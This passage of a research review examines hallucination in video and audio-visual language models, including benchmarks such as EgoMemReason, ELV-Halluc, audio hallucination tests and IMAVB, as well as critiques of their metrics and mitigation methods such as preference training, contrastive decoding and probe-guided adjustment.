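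The experiment leaves open how much a dense sample would help, although the researchers conclude that more frames alone will not solve the problem. Even their largest sample, 1,024 frames, is very sparse for this material. If those frames covered only the 25.9 hours that hold the evidence for an average question, they would be 91 seconds apart, and a ten-second event would have about a one in nine chance of appearing. In practice the frames start at the beginning of the recording, so the gaps are often wider.

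Longer output reduced accuracy more than adding frames did. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen-3-VL-8B to reason step by step before answering, its accuracy on the same video fell by about a third. This fits the version of the snowball effect in which mistakes in the model's own text lead to more mistakes.

### Wrong answers and hallucinations

A 60% error rate on EgoMemReason does not mean that the model hallucinated on 60% of the questions. The model has to choose one of the options and cannot abstain, and its choice does not reveal whether it misread the video or guessed. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. To score 39.6%, it needs

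*k* + 0.168 (1 − *k*) = 0.396, so *k* ≈ 0.27.

Such a model would get 60% of the questions wrong without having misread anything in the video.

Wang and colleagues drew 100 questions at random and inspected Gemini-3-Flash's failures to find their causes. In 28% of the failures, the model had the relevant images but misread details in them, which is the clearest case of hallucination. In 32% it missed important evidence, and in another 32% it had the right details but drew a wrong conclusion. In the remaining 8% it reasoned correctly but picked the wrong option. If these shares hold for the whole benchmark, misreadings explain about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions.

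Correct answers can also contain or hide errors. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which examines the reasoning models write before they answer, found hallucination rates below 15% for correct answers and above 30% for incorrect ones. Gong and colleagues applied a stricter test to three video systems and found that the video did not sufficiently support 42% to 65% of their correct answers. A correct guess, for example, can fail this test without containing anything false.

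Multiple-choice tests may also understate hallucination in everyday use, where a question such as "What happened yesterday?" needs a free-text answer. According to *SmartSight* (2025), video models tend to hallucinate more when they write freely than when they choose among options.

### Separating length from what comes with it

Questions about long stretches of video are harder for people as well. In *VideoOdyssey* (2026), people answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the evidence spanned less than half a minute and 74.5% when it spanned more than an hour. The researchers caution that this does not show that the longer span alone caused the drop. A similar decline in a model's scores may therefore partly reflect harder questions.

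Accuracy on other week-long recordings also varies widely with the type of question. *VMSA* (2026) describes a video agent that scored 66.8% on EgoLifeQA and 38.6% on EgoMemReason. Both tests use week-long egocentric video, but Wang and colleagues note that questions on earlier tests of this kind usually depend on a single moment or on less than ten minutes of footage. In *EgoWitness* (2026), models scored up to 91.7% on questions about someone's path through the rooms. On "latest-witness" questions, the hardest type for almost every model, Gemini scored 34.2%.

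Scores can be higher on recordings that span even longer periods. The recordings in *EgoMonth* (2026) cover 20 to 120 days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.2% for people. But the 20 participants recorded a little over 300 hours in total, or about 15 hours each, so the models had far less than months of footage to search.

Models also change quickly. *VMSA*, from November 2026, compares its agent on EgoMemReason with GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which by then were no longer their developers' newest models. The 39.6% is therefore a poor guide to the best that models could do by the end of 2026. The comparisons between question types and time spans are more likely to hold for newer models than the scores are.

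Chaudhari, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Never Look Back*, took more care to separate the effect of video length from that of question difficulty. GPT-5.4 answered each question twice, once with evidence from the video and once with only the question and its options. The difference between the two scores shows how much the evidence helped, even if questions about longer videos were easier or harder to guess.

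Accuracy fell as recordings grew longer when the evidence was 48 frames spread evenly from the start of the recording to the moment of the question. It did not fall when the evidence was a record made by LEDGER, a description step that examines a frame every four seconds and writes down where each object was and when.

The 48 frames are further apart in longer recordings, while LEDGER keeps its four-second interval, so sparse sampling is a likely reason for the difference. LEDGER also passes on only the few objects that best match the question, which may also contribute. But across all the questions, the record scored lower than the frames (38.5% compared with 44.4%) because it leaves out much of what people did.

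Subtitles can also reduce the effect of length. *DataVista* (2026) tests models on videos that present data. Without subtitles, GPT-5 scored 8.9 points lower on videos longer than nine minutes than on videos of up to three minutes. With subtitles, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap shrank from 5.1 to 1.2. The gaps shrank even though subtitles make the input longer, so the original gaps probably came from information that the models had failed to get from the pictures. Gemini-3.1-Pro was an exception, as subtitles raised its score on the longest videos by only 0.3 points.

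When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash only the clips that contained the evidence, its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 67.2%. Nearly half of its errors on the full week of video therefore occurred because the sampled frames missed the evidence or because other footage interfered. Even with only the relevant clips, the model failed on about a third of the questions.

Chaudhari and colleagues instead added footage, joining 212 recordings into 100 longer streams, and compared answers to the same 3,244 questions on the separate and joined versions. LEDGER lost little accuracy when the joined recordings showed the same house on different days, but when they came from different places, it was no more accurate than it was without video.

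LEDGER's accuracy on questions about the kitchen recordings fell by 8.0 points in the streams that changed scene. The drop was larger for the 29% of questions where the software had retrieved an object from an earlier recording. Accuracy on these fell from 42% to 24%, compared with 41% to 37% on the rest. The scene may not be the only cause, because the camera, the wearer and the length of the clips changed too. But adding another day of footage from the same house did little harm to accuracy, which suggests that the content of the added footage matters more than its length. ELV-Halluc, a benchmark for details attached to the wrong event, supports this, because such errors increase with the number of events in a video rather than its duration.

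## Real details attached to the wrong event

If errors increase with the number of events in a video, models may be mixing the events up. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *ELV-Halluc* to test this. Their opening example is a news programme in which the host holds papers during one story and a Starbucks cup appears in a later one. Asked whether the host holds a Starbucks cup during the earlier story, a model answers yes. It has recognised the cup but placed it in the wrong story.

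The researchers call this a semantic aggregation hallucination (SAH). The model identifies what the frames show but combines details from separate events. Huang and colleagues list the same error in their survey as "scene conflation". Siri Recap also attaches real details to the wrong person, but Apple removes the speakers' identities before the model writes anything. Video frames reach the model in order, so it usually has the information it needs to keep the events separate.

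### A true caption and two false ones

Lu and colleagues at the Chinese AI company SenseTime collected 500 YouTube videos and kept 348 that consist of two to ten clearly separate events on one theme, such as the stories in a news broadcast or the baskets in a basketball game. They used 200 of these, averaging just over 11 minutes, for the test and set aside the rest for training. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted a time-stamped caption for each event. Annotators then corrected times and facts, removed redundant segments and added missing events.

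GPT-4o wrote two false versions of a caption by changing one detail. In one basketball video, the true caption describes LeBron James dribbling past Marreese Speights and dunking. The borrowed version, which the researchers call "in-video", replaces Speights with Shaun Livingston, who appears in an earlier event in the same video. The invented version, which they call "out-video", replaces Speights with Kevin Durant, whom none of the video's captions mention. For the kitchen recording, "Lena swallows a tablet" would be borrowed and "Lena swallows a spoonful of honey" would be invented.

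The researchers show the model one caption at a time and ask whether it is totally correct. They then score the answers in pairs, each made up of the true caption and one false version. A model passes a pair only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one. A model that accepts every caption, or rejects every caption, therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random between yes and no passes about a quarter of the pairs.

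Each video supplies eight sets of three captions, two for each of four kinds of detail:

- visual details, such as colours, positions and on-screen text
- objects, which include people
- actions
- declarative content, meaning statements about a situation or outcome, such as "Team A is leading"

The whole test has 1,600 pairs with a borrowed detail and 1,600 with an invented one.

### From two accuracies to one ratio

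A model may accept an invented detail because it misread the frames, never received the right ones or relied on its language prior. Any of these can also make it accept a borrowed detail, but so can mixing up two events. If the two false captions are otherwise equally hard to reject, the difference in accuracy shows how much mixing adds. Lu and colleagues define

SAH ratio = (OutAcc − InAcc) / (1 − InAcc),

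where OutAcc is the accuracy on pairs with an invented detail and InAcc is the accuracy on pairs with a borrowed one. With accuracies of 30% and 20%, the ratio is

(0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125, or 12.5%.

In 100 sets of captions, such a model fails on 80 borrowed pairs and 70 invented pairs. The ten extra failures on borrowed pairs are attributed to mixing, and they make up 12.5% of the 80.

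Lu and colleagues tested 14 open models and two closed ones. The table shows eight of them, with accuracies averaged over the four kinds of detail. The last column divides the difference between the two accuracies by OutAcc instead. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Borrowed (InAcc) | Invented (OutAcc) | SAH ratio | Difference ÷ OutAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 | −19 |
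| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.2 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4 | 22.0 | 8.8 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 17.7 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 27.4 | 31.4 | 5.4 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.0 | 34.1 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7 | 55.5 | 9.8 | 9 |

All the models except LLaVA-Video did worse on details borrowed from another event, though for several the difference was tiny. Only four of the 16 averaged more than the 25% expected from random guessing. The supplement to *ELV-Halluc* (CVPR 2026) explains that the others scored lower because models that cannot tell a true caption from a false one tend to give the same answer to both. Gemini may have led partly because it drafted the captions.

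Larger models were more accurate overall but did not consistently have lower SAH ratios. According to PaperNotes' *ELV-Halluc*, a summary of the conference version, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 23.6% with an SAH ratio of 2.3%. The Qwen3-VL versions that reason before answering had lower ratios than those that answer directly.

### More events and more frames

For the four models that Lu and colleagues examined by number of events, the SAH ratio tended to rise as the number of events in a video increased from four to ten. It showed no consistent link to duration, which ranged from under three minutes to over 21. The two can vary separately, since a ten-minute video may contain three long news stories or ten short baskets. If the models were simply bad at handling long inputs, the ratio should have risen with duration rather than with the number of events. But videos with more events may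 also differ in subject, which the researchers did not hold constant.

They also varied the number of frames, from 16 to 256 for the Qwen2.5-VL models and from 16 to 64 for InternVL3. With more frames, accuracy and the SAH ratio both rose for most models. The models hallucinated less overall, but mixing appeared to account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Lu and colleagues suggest that extra frames reduce a model's uncertainty about the video while giving it more details to mix up.

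The ratio was highest for visual details and lowest for declarative content. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ratio calculated from the accuracies is 17.6% for visual details, 16.0% for objects, 8.9% for actions and −7.6% for declarative content. The researchers attribute this to how fast each kind of detail changes. A shirt colour may change with every event, while a statement about which team is leading can stay true across several.

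However, a faster rate of change cannot explain a ratio of −7.6%. If a model kept events perfectly separate, the ratio should be zero. A negative value means the model was worse at rejecting invented statements than borrowed ones, so something other than mixing affected the comparison.

### Problems with the ratio

One of the two false captions is often easier to reject than the other. In a video of Boston playing Golden State, the true caption names Derrick White, in a white jersey. The borrowed version names his teammate Jaylen Brown, also in white, and the invented version names LeBron James, in a black jersey. A model can reject the invented version from the jersey colour alone.

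A television report about car tariffs is a clearer case. The invented caption replaces footage of ports full of containers with "expansive fields of sunflowers", which a reader could reject without watching the video. The borrowed caption keeps the ports but replaces footage of President Trump signing documents with footage of his inauguration. Three of five models accepted the borrowed caption and rejected the invented one, which the researchers present as an example of SAH. The models could equally have rejected the invented caption because sunflowers are out of place in a report about cars.

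Sometimes the borrowed detail fits the story less well than the invented one. In a story about measles, for example, the borrowed caption puts the flags of the United States and Ukraine on the screen behind the presenter, while the invented caption puts a COVID-19 test there. If GPT-4o's edits made borrowed details fit worse for some kinds of detail and invented details fit worse for others, this could produce much of the pattern that the researchers attribute to speed of change. GPT-4o also checked the invented details against the captions rather than the video, so an invented detail could actually be on screen if the annotators did not mention it.

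A cleaner test would keep the borrowed caption but remove its source event from the video. The caption would be just as plausible, so any improvement would show how much the other event had misled the model.

Averaging can also hide mixing. Lu and colleagues single out Qwen2.5-VL-32B for its ratio of 0.2% and suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to combine visual details well. But its accuracy was 8.0 points lower on borrowed visual details than on invented ones, and 8.0 points higher on borrowed declarative content than on invented declarative content, so the differences cancel out when averaged.

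The formula also caps the ratio at OutAcc, the value it takes when InAcc is zero. GPT-4o passed 9.2% of the invented pairs, so its ratio could not have exceeded 9.2% even if it had been fooled by every borrowed detail. Gemini's could have reached 55.5%. A ratio near zero may mean that a model doesn't confuse events, or that it can hardly do the task. SmolVLM-2.2B, for example, had a ratio of 0.5% and an average accuracy of 1%.

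The last column of the table avoids this ceiling. It shows the percentage of a model's successes with invented details that disappear when the detail is borrowed instead. Gemini has the highest SAH ratio but loses only 9% of its successes, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B loses 45%. This measure is also unreliable at very low accuracies, as the −19% for LLaVA-Video shows, and it doesn't correct for uneven edits.

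The ceiling also complicates the result for frame counts. Suppose a model always loses a quarter of its successes when details are borrowed. If extra frames raise its OutAcc from 10% to 30%, its SAH ratio rises from 2.7% to 9.7%, even though it is no more likely to mix up events. The result for the number of events is harder to explain this way, because more events would probably lower both accuracy and the ratio.

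Other evidence suggests that the ratio does measure something about time. In the conference supplement, the researchers ranked models from three families on several benchmarks. Models with low SAH ratios tended to do well on Charades-STA, which tests whether a model can find when an action takes place. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.32 with HallusionBench, which tests hallucination on single images, and below 0.2 with overall ELV-Halluc accuracy and with two tests of general and long-video understanding.

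They also measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, meaning the weights that determine how much each frame contributes to the model's calculations. For each of the model's 28 layers, they computed the average position of this attention in the video:

C = Σ *i·aᵢ* / Σ *aᵢ*,

where *aᵢ* is the weight on frame number *i*. False captions pulled this average away from the event in question. The shift was negligible in the first 18 layers. In the last ten it was large, and about twice as large for borrowed details as for invented ones. The researchers conclude that the model goes wrong while combining what it has recognised. But borrowed declarative content caused the largest shift of the four kinds, although declarative content has the lowest SAH ratio, so the two measures disagree about which details models mix up most.

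### Advertisements in the middle of a documentary

The events in an ELV-Halluc video share a theme, so a model might confuse them because they look alike. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, tested whether models also mix events that have nothing to do with each other. In one of their examples, a documentary about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson contains an advertisement for McDonald's. They asked three kinds of question about each video:

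- a mixing question, such as whether Tyson is having McDonald's
- a control question about something absent from the whole video, such as whether he is having ramen
- a question about something true, such as whether he is explaining black holes

The control question measures how often a model answers yes regardless of what the video contains. The true question identifies models that avoid mistakes by answering no to everything. The researchers made some of the 1,306 videos by inserting or joining clips. The rest were YouTube videos with sponsored segments that the creators had included. The table gives average error rates for 11 open models, in per cent.

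| Type of video | Mixing question | Control question | True question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long video with an inserted advertisement | 26.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Two clips joined together | 23.9 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Five clips joined together | 27.1 | 11.6 | 16.9 |
| YouTube video with a sponsored segment | 30.2 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

On average, models wrongly said yes to the mixing question at least twice as often as to the control question. Every model made the mixing error more often than the control error on every type of video, except Qwen3-VL 8B on inserted advertisements, where it made each error about 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL 8B also wrongly denied about 20% of the true events in those videos and 37% in the videos with sponsored segments, so its low mixing rate partly reflects a tendency to answer no. Gemma 4 31B had a similar mixing rate on inserted advertisements but denied only 10% of true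 events. Phi-4-Multimodal said yes to 63% of the mixing questions and 41% of the controls.

GPT-5.5, which received 16 frames from each video, mixed events much less often than most of the open models. It still answered 4% to 6% of the mixing questions wrong, two to four times its error rate on the control questions. People who answered a sample of 270 questions made mixing errors at most 3.3% of the time.

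Chew and colleagues say that the models treat a video as a "bag of events", an unordered collection. They take the phrase from "bag of words", a name for systems that register which words a sentence contains but not how they fit together. The description is slightly too strong, because the models mixed clips more often when the clips were closer together, and distance would make no difference in an unordered collection. The models apparently keep some information about when things happened, but not enough to connect each person reliably with the right event.

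As the researchers raised the number of frames for Qwen3.5 9B from eight to 256, it denied fewer true events, but its mixing errors did not decline. With more frames, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Molmo2 4B made more mixing errors on videos with sponsored segments. These error rates don't have the ceiling that affects the SAH ratio, so they better support the idea that extra frames can give a model more details to confuse.

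The comparison still assumes that ramen is as plausible as McDonald's. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *NOAH*, avoided this problem by changing the video instead of the question. They asked three models to describe a video from eight frames, then added a ninth frame from a different video and asked again. That single frame slightly increased the share of described events that the models had invented or misinterpreted, from 48.3% to 52.3%, from 46.3% to 47.9%, and from 24.9% to 26.6%.

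In a separate test, Lee and colleagues found that more frames mostly reduced such errors. The rate for the model mPLUG-Owl3 fell from 36.7% with eight frames to 21.5% with 64. This is compatible with Chew and colleagues' results because Lee and colleagues counted every kind of invented or misread event, and a model given more frames may misread fewer events while still mixing up the ones it recognises.

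### Telling the model where each frame belongs

Because SAH involves putting details in the wrong place, Lu and colleagues first tried changing how a model represents position. Many language models use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates the numbers for each token by an angle that grows with its position, so that comparing two tokens gives a result that depends on how far apart they are. Ordinary RoPE numbers all tokens in one sequence, although a video has height and width as well as time. The variant m-RoPE gives each token a separate position in each of these three dimensions, and VideoRoPE adapts the idea further for video.

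The researchers compared versions of Qwen2-VL with different position encodings. The SAH ratio was 2.2% with TAD-RoPE, 1.8% with ordinary RoPE, 0.95% with m-RoPE and 0.88% with VideoRoPE.

However, none of these versions passed even 3% of the pairs. In counts, the model with ordinary RoPE passed 15 of the 1,600 borrowed pairs and 44 of the 1,600 invented ones. With VideoRoPE it passed 19 and 33. The ratio halved mainly because the model got worse at rejecting invented details, and its total passes fell from 59 to 52. Better position encoding may well reduce mixing, but this experiment provides almost no evidence that it does.

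### Training the model to prefer the true caption

Lu and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method gives a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjusts it to make the preferred one relatively more likely. Here the prompt asked for a detailed caption of a particular stretch of video, the preferred response was the true caption and the rejected response was a false version. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

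−log σ( β [ log(*p*(T)/*p₀*(T)) − log(*p*(F)/*p₀*(F)) ] ).

T is the true caption and F is the false one. *p* is the probability the model now gives a caption, and *p₀* is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Because the two captions are almost identical, the training signal comes mainly from the detail that differs.

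The researchers built 4,000 pairs with borrowed details and 4,000 with invented ones from the 148 videos they had set aside.

| Training | Average accuracy | SAH ratio | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 8.3% | – |
| 4,000 borrowed pairs | 16.2% | 6.0% | −27.7% |
| 4,000 invented pairs | 16.0% | 8.6% | +3.6% |
| All 8,000 pairs | 16.4% | 8.4% | +1.2% |

The 27.7% reduction reported in *ELV-Halluc* came from the 4,000 borrowed pairs alone, although the conference abstract attributes it to the full set of 8,000 pairs. Adding the invented pairs removed the benefit. Evidently, training a model to reject things that never appear in the video does not teach it when the things in the video happened.

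The reduction is also smaller than it sounds. The published averages and ratios imply that retraining raised accuracy on borrowed details from about 12.3% to 13.6% and lowered accuracy on invented details from about 19.5% to 18.8%. That means the model passed about 22 more borrowed pairs out of 1,600 and about 12 fewer invented ones. Retraining did not appear to harm general video understanding, since the model's Video-MME score rose from 61.9% to 62.3%.

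EVA (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent that requests frames as it works, is built on the same model and did better. Accuracy rose from the original model's 14.4% to 24.2% on borrowed details, and from 22.0% to 27.9% on invented ones. The SAH ratio fell from 8.8% to 5.0%, this time with both accuracies rising. The captions in ELV-Halluc state when each event begins and ends, so EVA can load only those frames and leave out the other events. Its improvement may therefore come from having fewer details to mix up rather than from being better at keeping them apart.

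Zhang and colleagues also retested some of the older models and got SAH ratios about twice as high as those Lu and colleagues had published (2.2% instead of 1.0% for GPT-4o, and 6.2% instead of 3.0% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B). Lu and colleagues had run four other models three times each and found stable results, so the discrepancies may come from different settings. The discrepancies are as large as many of the differences between models, and about as large as the improvement from preference training.

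### Correcting each word as the model writes

Some researchers leave the model's training alone and change how it chooses its words. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, published such a method, ARP-CD, in October 2026. It runs the model on two versions of the same video. One is the normal input. For the other, the software slightly alters the numbers that represent the frames, in the direction that most reduces the model's attention to them. The model then scores each possible next word *w* with both versions, and ARP-CD combines the scores:

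new score(*w*) = (1 + α) · normal score(*w*) − α · weakened score(*w*).

Suppose α is 0.5 and the model is describing Lena in the kitchen. "Boils" scores 2.2 with both the original and the weakened frames, because it comes from the language prior and does not depend on the picture. "Chops" scores 2.0 with the original frames and 1.0 with the weakened ones. The new scores are 2.2 for "boils" and 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5 for "chops", so the model writes "chops". A further rule excludes words that were very unlikely to begin with.

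Cai and colleagues tested ARP-CD on four open models. On EventHallusion, a benchmark that uses rare events and misleading questions, scores rose by 3 to 19 percentage points. On VideoHallucer, three models gained 1.3 to 4.0 points, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video fell from 26.4% to 25.7%. With ARP-CD, the two models they timed took roughly four to six times as long to answer. The method needs access to a model's internal calculations, so users cannot apply it to a closed model offered only through a company's service.

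Cai and colleagues did not test the method on ELV-Halluc, where it may help less. Contrasting the two versions penalises words that do not depend on the picture, but a real detail attached to the wrong event does depend on it. If the model is about to write, wrongly, that Lena took the tablet, weakening the frames lowers the score for "tablet" too, because the tablet is in the video. The correction might then favour the wrong sentence as much as the right one.

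The hallucination benchmarks used to test such methods also have short videos, which give models little opportunity to mix events. According to Lu and colleagues, videos average 86 seconds in VideoHallucer and 11 seconds in EventHallusion, compared with 672 seconds in ELV-Halluc. Cai and colleagues also tested on Video-MME, which includes videos up to an hour long, and all four models improved by 0.6 to 7.2 points. But Video-MME tests general understanding, so those gains do not show whether the models had stopped attaching details to the wrong event.

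## Reporting sounds and sights that were never recorded

Besides attaching details from a video to the wrong event, models report things that are nowhere in the recording, often because another part of the input suggests them. For example, a model may report the sound of digging because the picture shows tools, or music because the question asks where the music is coming from.

### Sounds inferred from the picture

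In *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the University of Maryland tested whether models report sounds that they could only have inferred from the images. In one example, they asked the open model VideoLLaMA2 to describe the sounds in a video that showed digging tools. It reported digging when given the video without its soundtrack, and digging and a barking dog when given both. Neither sound was in the recording.

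The full test has 1,000 questions about 300 egocentric videos and divides sounds into foreground and background. Foreground sounds come from the camera wearer's own actions, such as running a blender. Background sounds come from the surroundings, such as wind or music.

Some questions are about sounds that are present, and others are about plausible sounds that are absent. For example, a model may be asked where the hissing is coming from in a kitchen where nobody is frying anything, and the correct reply is that there is no hissing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

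| Model | Absent, foreground | Absent, background | Real, foreground | Real, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.3 | 39.5 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 20.7 | 30.4 | 35.2 | 52.6 |
| MiniCPM | 19.3 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 21.2 | 20.5 | 28.5 | 44.5 |

Even the best model, Qwen2.5-Omni, gave wrong answers to about 73% of the questions about absent foreground sounds and about 60% of those about absent background sounds. When asked where the music was coming from in a video without music, it listed a speaker on the bed, a phone or a radio as possible sources, and VideoLLaMA2 answered that the music came from the person's handbag.

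Three of the four models did worse on absent foreground sounds than on absent background sounds. This would be expected if they guess from the picture, because the picture usually shows what the wearer is doing. All four also did worse on real foreground sounds than on real background sounds, but they had to name the source of a foreground sound and only say whether a background sound was present. A model can get the background questions right by habitually saying yes.

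About half of the 1,000 questions are open-ended and half are yes-or-no. If the questions about absent sounds are split the same way, a model that guesses at random on the yes-or-no questions and accepts the premise of every open-ended one would score about 25%. Most of the scores on absent sounds are therefore close to what a model could get without listening.

Another weakness is that the answer key relies on Qwen2.5-Omni's captions of the soundtracks. A text model wrote the questions from those captions and from human notes on the wearer's actions. People then removed redundant and badly worded questions, but Seth, Mei and colleagues do not describe anyone listening to confirm that a sound was absent. If the captions missed some faint music, a model that detected it would be marked wrong. This favours Qwen2.5-Omni, because its own captions determined which sounds counted as present.

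*EgoAVU* (2026) found a similar problem using a related test, on which models scored below 43%. When asked about a sound source that was absent, Qwen2.5-Omni often invented one that fitted the picture. A version retrained on egocentric video with matching descriptions of sound made this mistake less often.

### The earlier and broader test

Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *EGOILLUSION*, covered sight as well as sound, with 8,000 questions about 1,400 egocentric videos that mostly last between 30 seconds and five minutes. Software added background objects and sounds to existing descriptions of the videos, and people corrected the results. Annotators then wrote the questions and made many of them misleading, in one of three ways:

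- They asked about something absent. "Where did the person leave their keys?" might become "Why did the person leave their hat?" in a video with no hat.
- They replaced the object the wearer was handling with another object in view.
- They changed the order of events, so that actions no longer matched the sounds they made.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the models, at 59.4%, followed by MiniCPM at 58.9% and GPT-4o at 58.8%. People scored 86.1%. Size made no difference for LLaVA-OneVision, whose versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both scored 58.1%. Recognising sounds was especially hard for the four models that accept audio, which scored between 50.1% and 52.6%, compared with 86.3% for people. Google and OpenAI have since replaced their models several times.

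To compare the two channels, Seth, Tyagi and colleagues altered 200 items by either adding unrelated noise to the soundtrack or replacing the main object in the question. A model had to answer both the original and the altered version correctly. Accuracy fell below 50% in both cases, and the altered sound lowered accuracy more than the altered object did. The scoring explains some of the fall, since a model that is right 59% of the time, independently on each version, gets both right only 35% of the time, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two alterations.

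The researchers also sorted 1,000 wrong answers by hand and attributed 48.6% of Gemini's errors and 43.7% of MiniCPM's to perception. However, wrong answers alone cannot confirm that perception was the cause, because a model may give the same answer whether it failed to detect that there was no hat or detected this and explained the hat anyway.

### One false detail in a question about a film

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures by examining the models' internal calculations. Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film clips of one to five minutes. They kept the clips the same and changed only the questions.

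Each question has a premise, which identifies a moment, and a query about that moment. In one clip, a man in a dark suit faces a younger man in a maroon polo shirt, and the question is what colour dress the woman in the doorway is wearing. The misleading version describes the shirt as blue and is otherwise identical. In a matching pair about sound, the question is what the man says next as he pleads over a delicate string melody. The misleading version mentions a loud drumbeat instead of the strings.

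The model chooses from six options. Four are possible answers to the question, and the other two are objections, one that the question's visual detail is incorrect and one that its audio detail is. Each clip has four questions. Two contain a premise about sight, one true and one false, and two contain a premise about sound, again one true and one false. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers checked all 500 videos by hand. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the two objections are always listed last.

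| Model | Sight, true premise | Sound, true premise | Sight, false premise | Sound, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0 | 71.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8 | 69.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
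| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

Seven of the eight open models almost never correctly objected to false premises, and four of them caught no false premises about sound. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught many more but answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly, partly because they also objected to true premises.

The order of the options explains some of this. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled them, the share of false premises about sight that Qwen3-Omni caught fell from 72.8% to 43.5%, so it had apparently tended to choose the last options. Gemini's share barely changed, at 91.9%. Video-SALMONN-2's share for false premises about sound rose from zero to 15.9%.

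One channel can also interfere with the other. Qwen3-Omni caught 14.4 percentage points more of the false premises about sound when it wasn't given the video, and three other models caught five or six points more of those about sight without the sound. But MiniCPM-o did worse when either channel was removed, and several models hardly changed, so interference doesn't explain the failures in general. None of the seven alternative prompts solved the problem.

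### Looking for the mismatch inside the model

On the way to an answer, each layer of a model produces lists of numbers called hidden states. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these numbers whether the premise was false:

*P*(false premise) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the input, *w* and *b* are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. For each layer, the researchers trained the probe on some clips and tested it on others, then reported the best layer. They could probe only the open models, because Google does not give outsiders access to Gemini's hidden states.

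For visual premises, the probes told true from false with 76.5% to 86.0% accuracy in seven of the eight models. In the eighth, Baichuan-Omni, the probe reached 99% at a very early layer, and the researchers left this model out of some comparisons as uninformative. The gap between probe and model was clearest in OmniVinci, where a probe separated true from false premises with 84.4% accuracy but the model itself caught 6.6% of the false ones.

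However, a probe might succeed without using information from the film, because the language model that wrote the false details may have favoured certain words, and the hidden states also contain the question. A classifier given only the words of the questions was right 73.4% of the time for sight and 71.4% for sound. The researchers therefore removed from the hidden states whatever they could predict from the text, and trained new probes on the rest.

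For sight, again excluding Baichuan-Omni, these probes were still right 76.7% to 80.7% of the time, three to seven points better than the words alone. For sound, they were right only 65.0% to 69.5% of the time, worse than the words alone. Each probe had two true premises for every false one, so a classifier that called every premise true would be right 66.7% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models fail more at acting on the mismatch than at perceiving it. Their evidence supports this for sight, although the signal is modest after removing the effect of wording. They acknowledge that the evidence for sound is weaker, and the 66.7% baseline weakens it further. The models may not have detected that the music was wrong.

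Most of the models also do not seem to have favored an objection at an earlier layer and then switched to another answer. The researchers converted the hidden states at each layer directly into an answer, as if the model had stopped there. In four of the models, the average probability of the correct objection to a false premise about sight did not exceed 21% at any layer, while the right answer for true premises about sight peaked at 64% to 73%. The hidden states contained the information that the probe found, but not in a form that the model's output step used.

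Some of these errors can be interpreted more charitably. A model that answers "red" when asked about the woman's dress has said something true about the film, even if it has not corrected the question's mistake about the man's shirt. A person might answer the same way. The test still counts this as a failure because the objection was one of the options, but letting an error pass is milder than adding a new one, as a model does when it names a handbag as the source of music that nobody played.

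### Putting the signal back into the answer

If the hidden states contain useful information about false premises, software should be able to use it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with an intervention called probe-guided logit adjustment. A model gives every option a score, or logit, and chooses the highest. The software raises the scores of the two objections when a probe indicates that the premise is false:

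new score = old score + *G* (*s*Δ + δ).

Δ is the gap between the best ordinary answer and the best objection. *s* and δ are constants the researchers tuned. *G* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the probe's confidence. A further small correction offsets any preference for one objection over the other.

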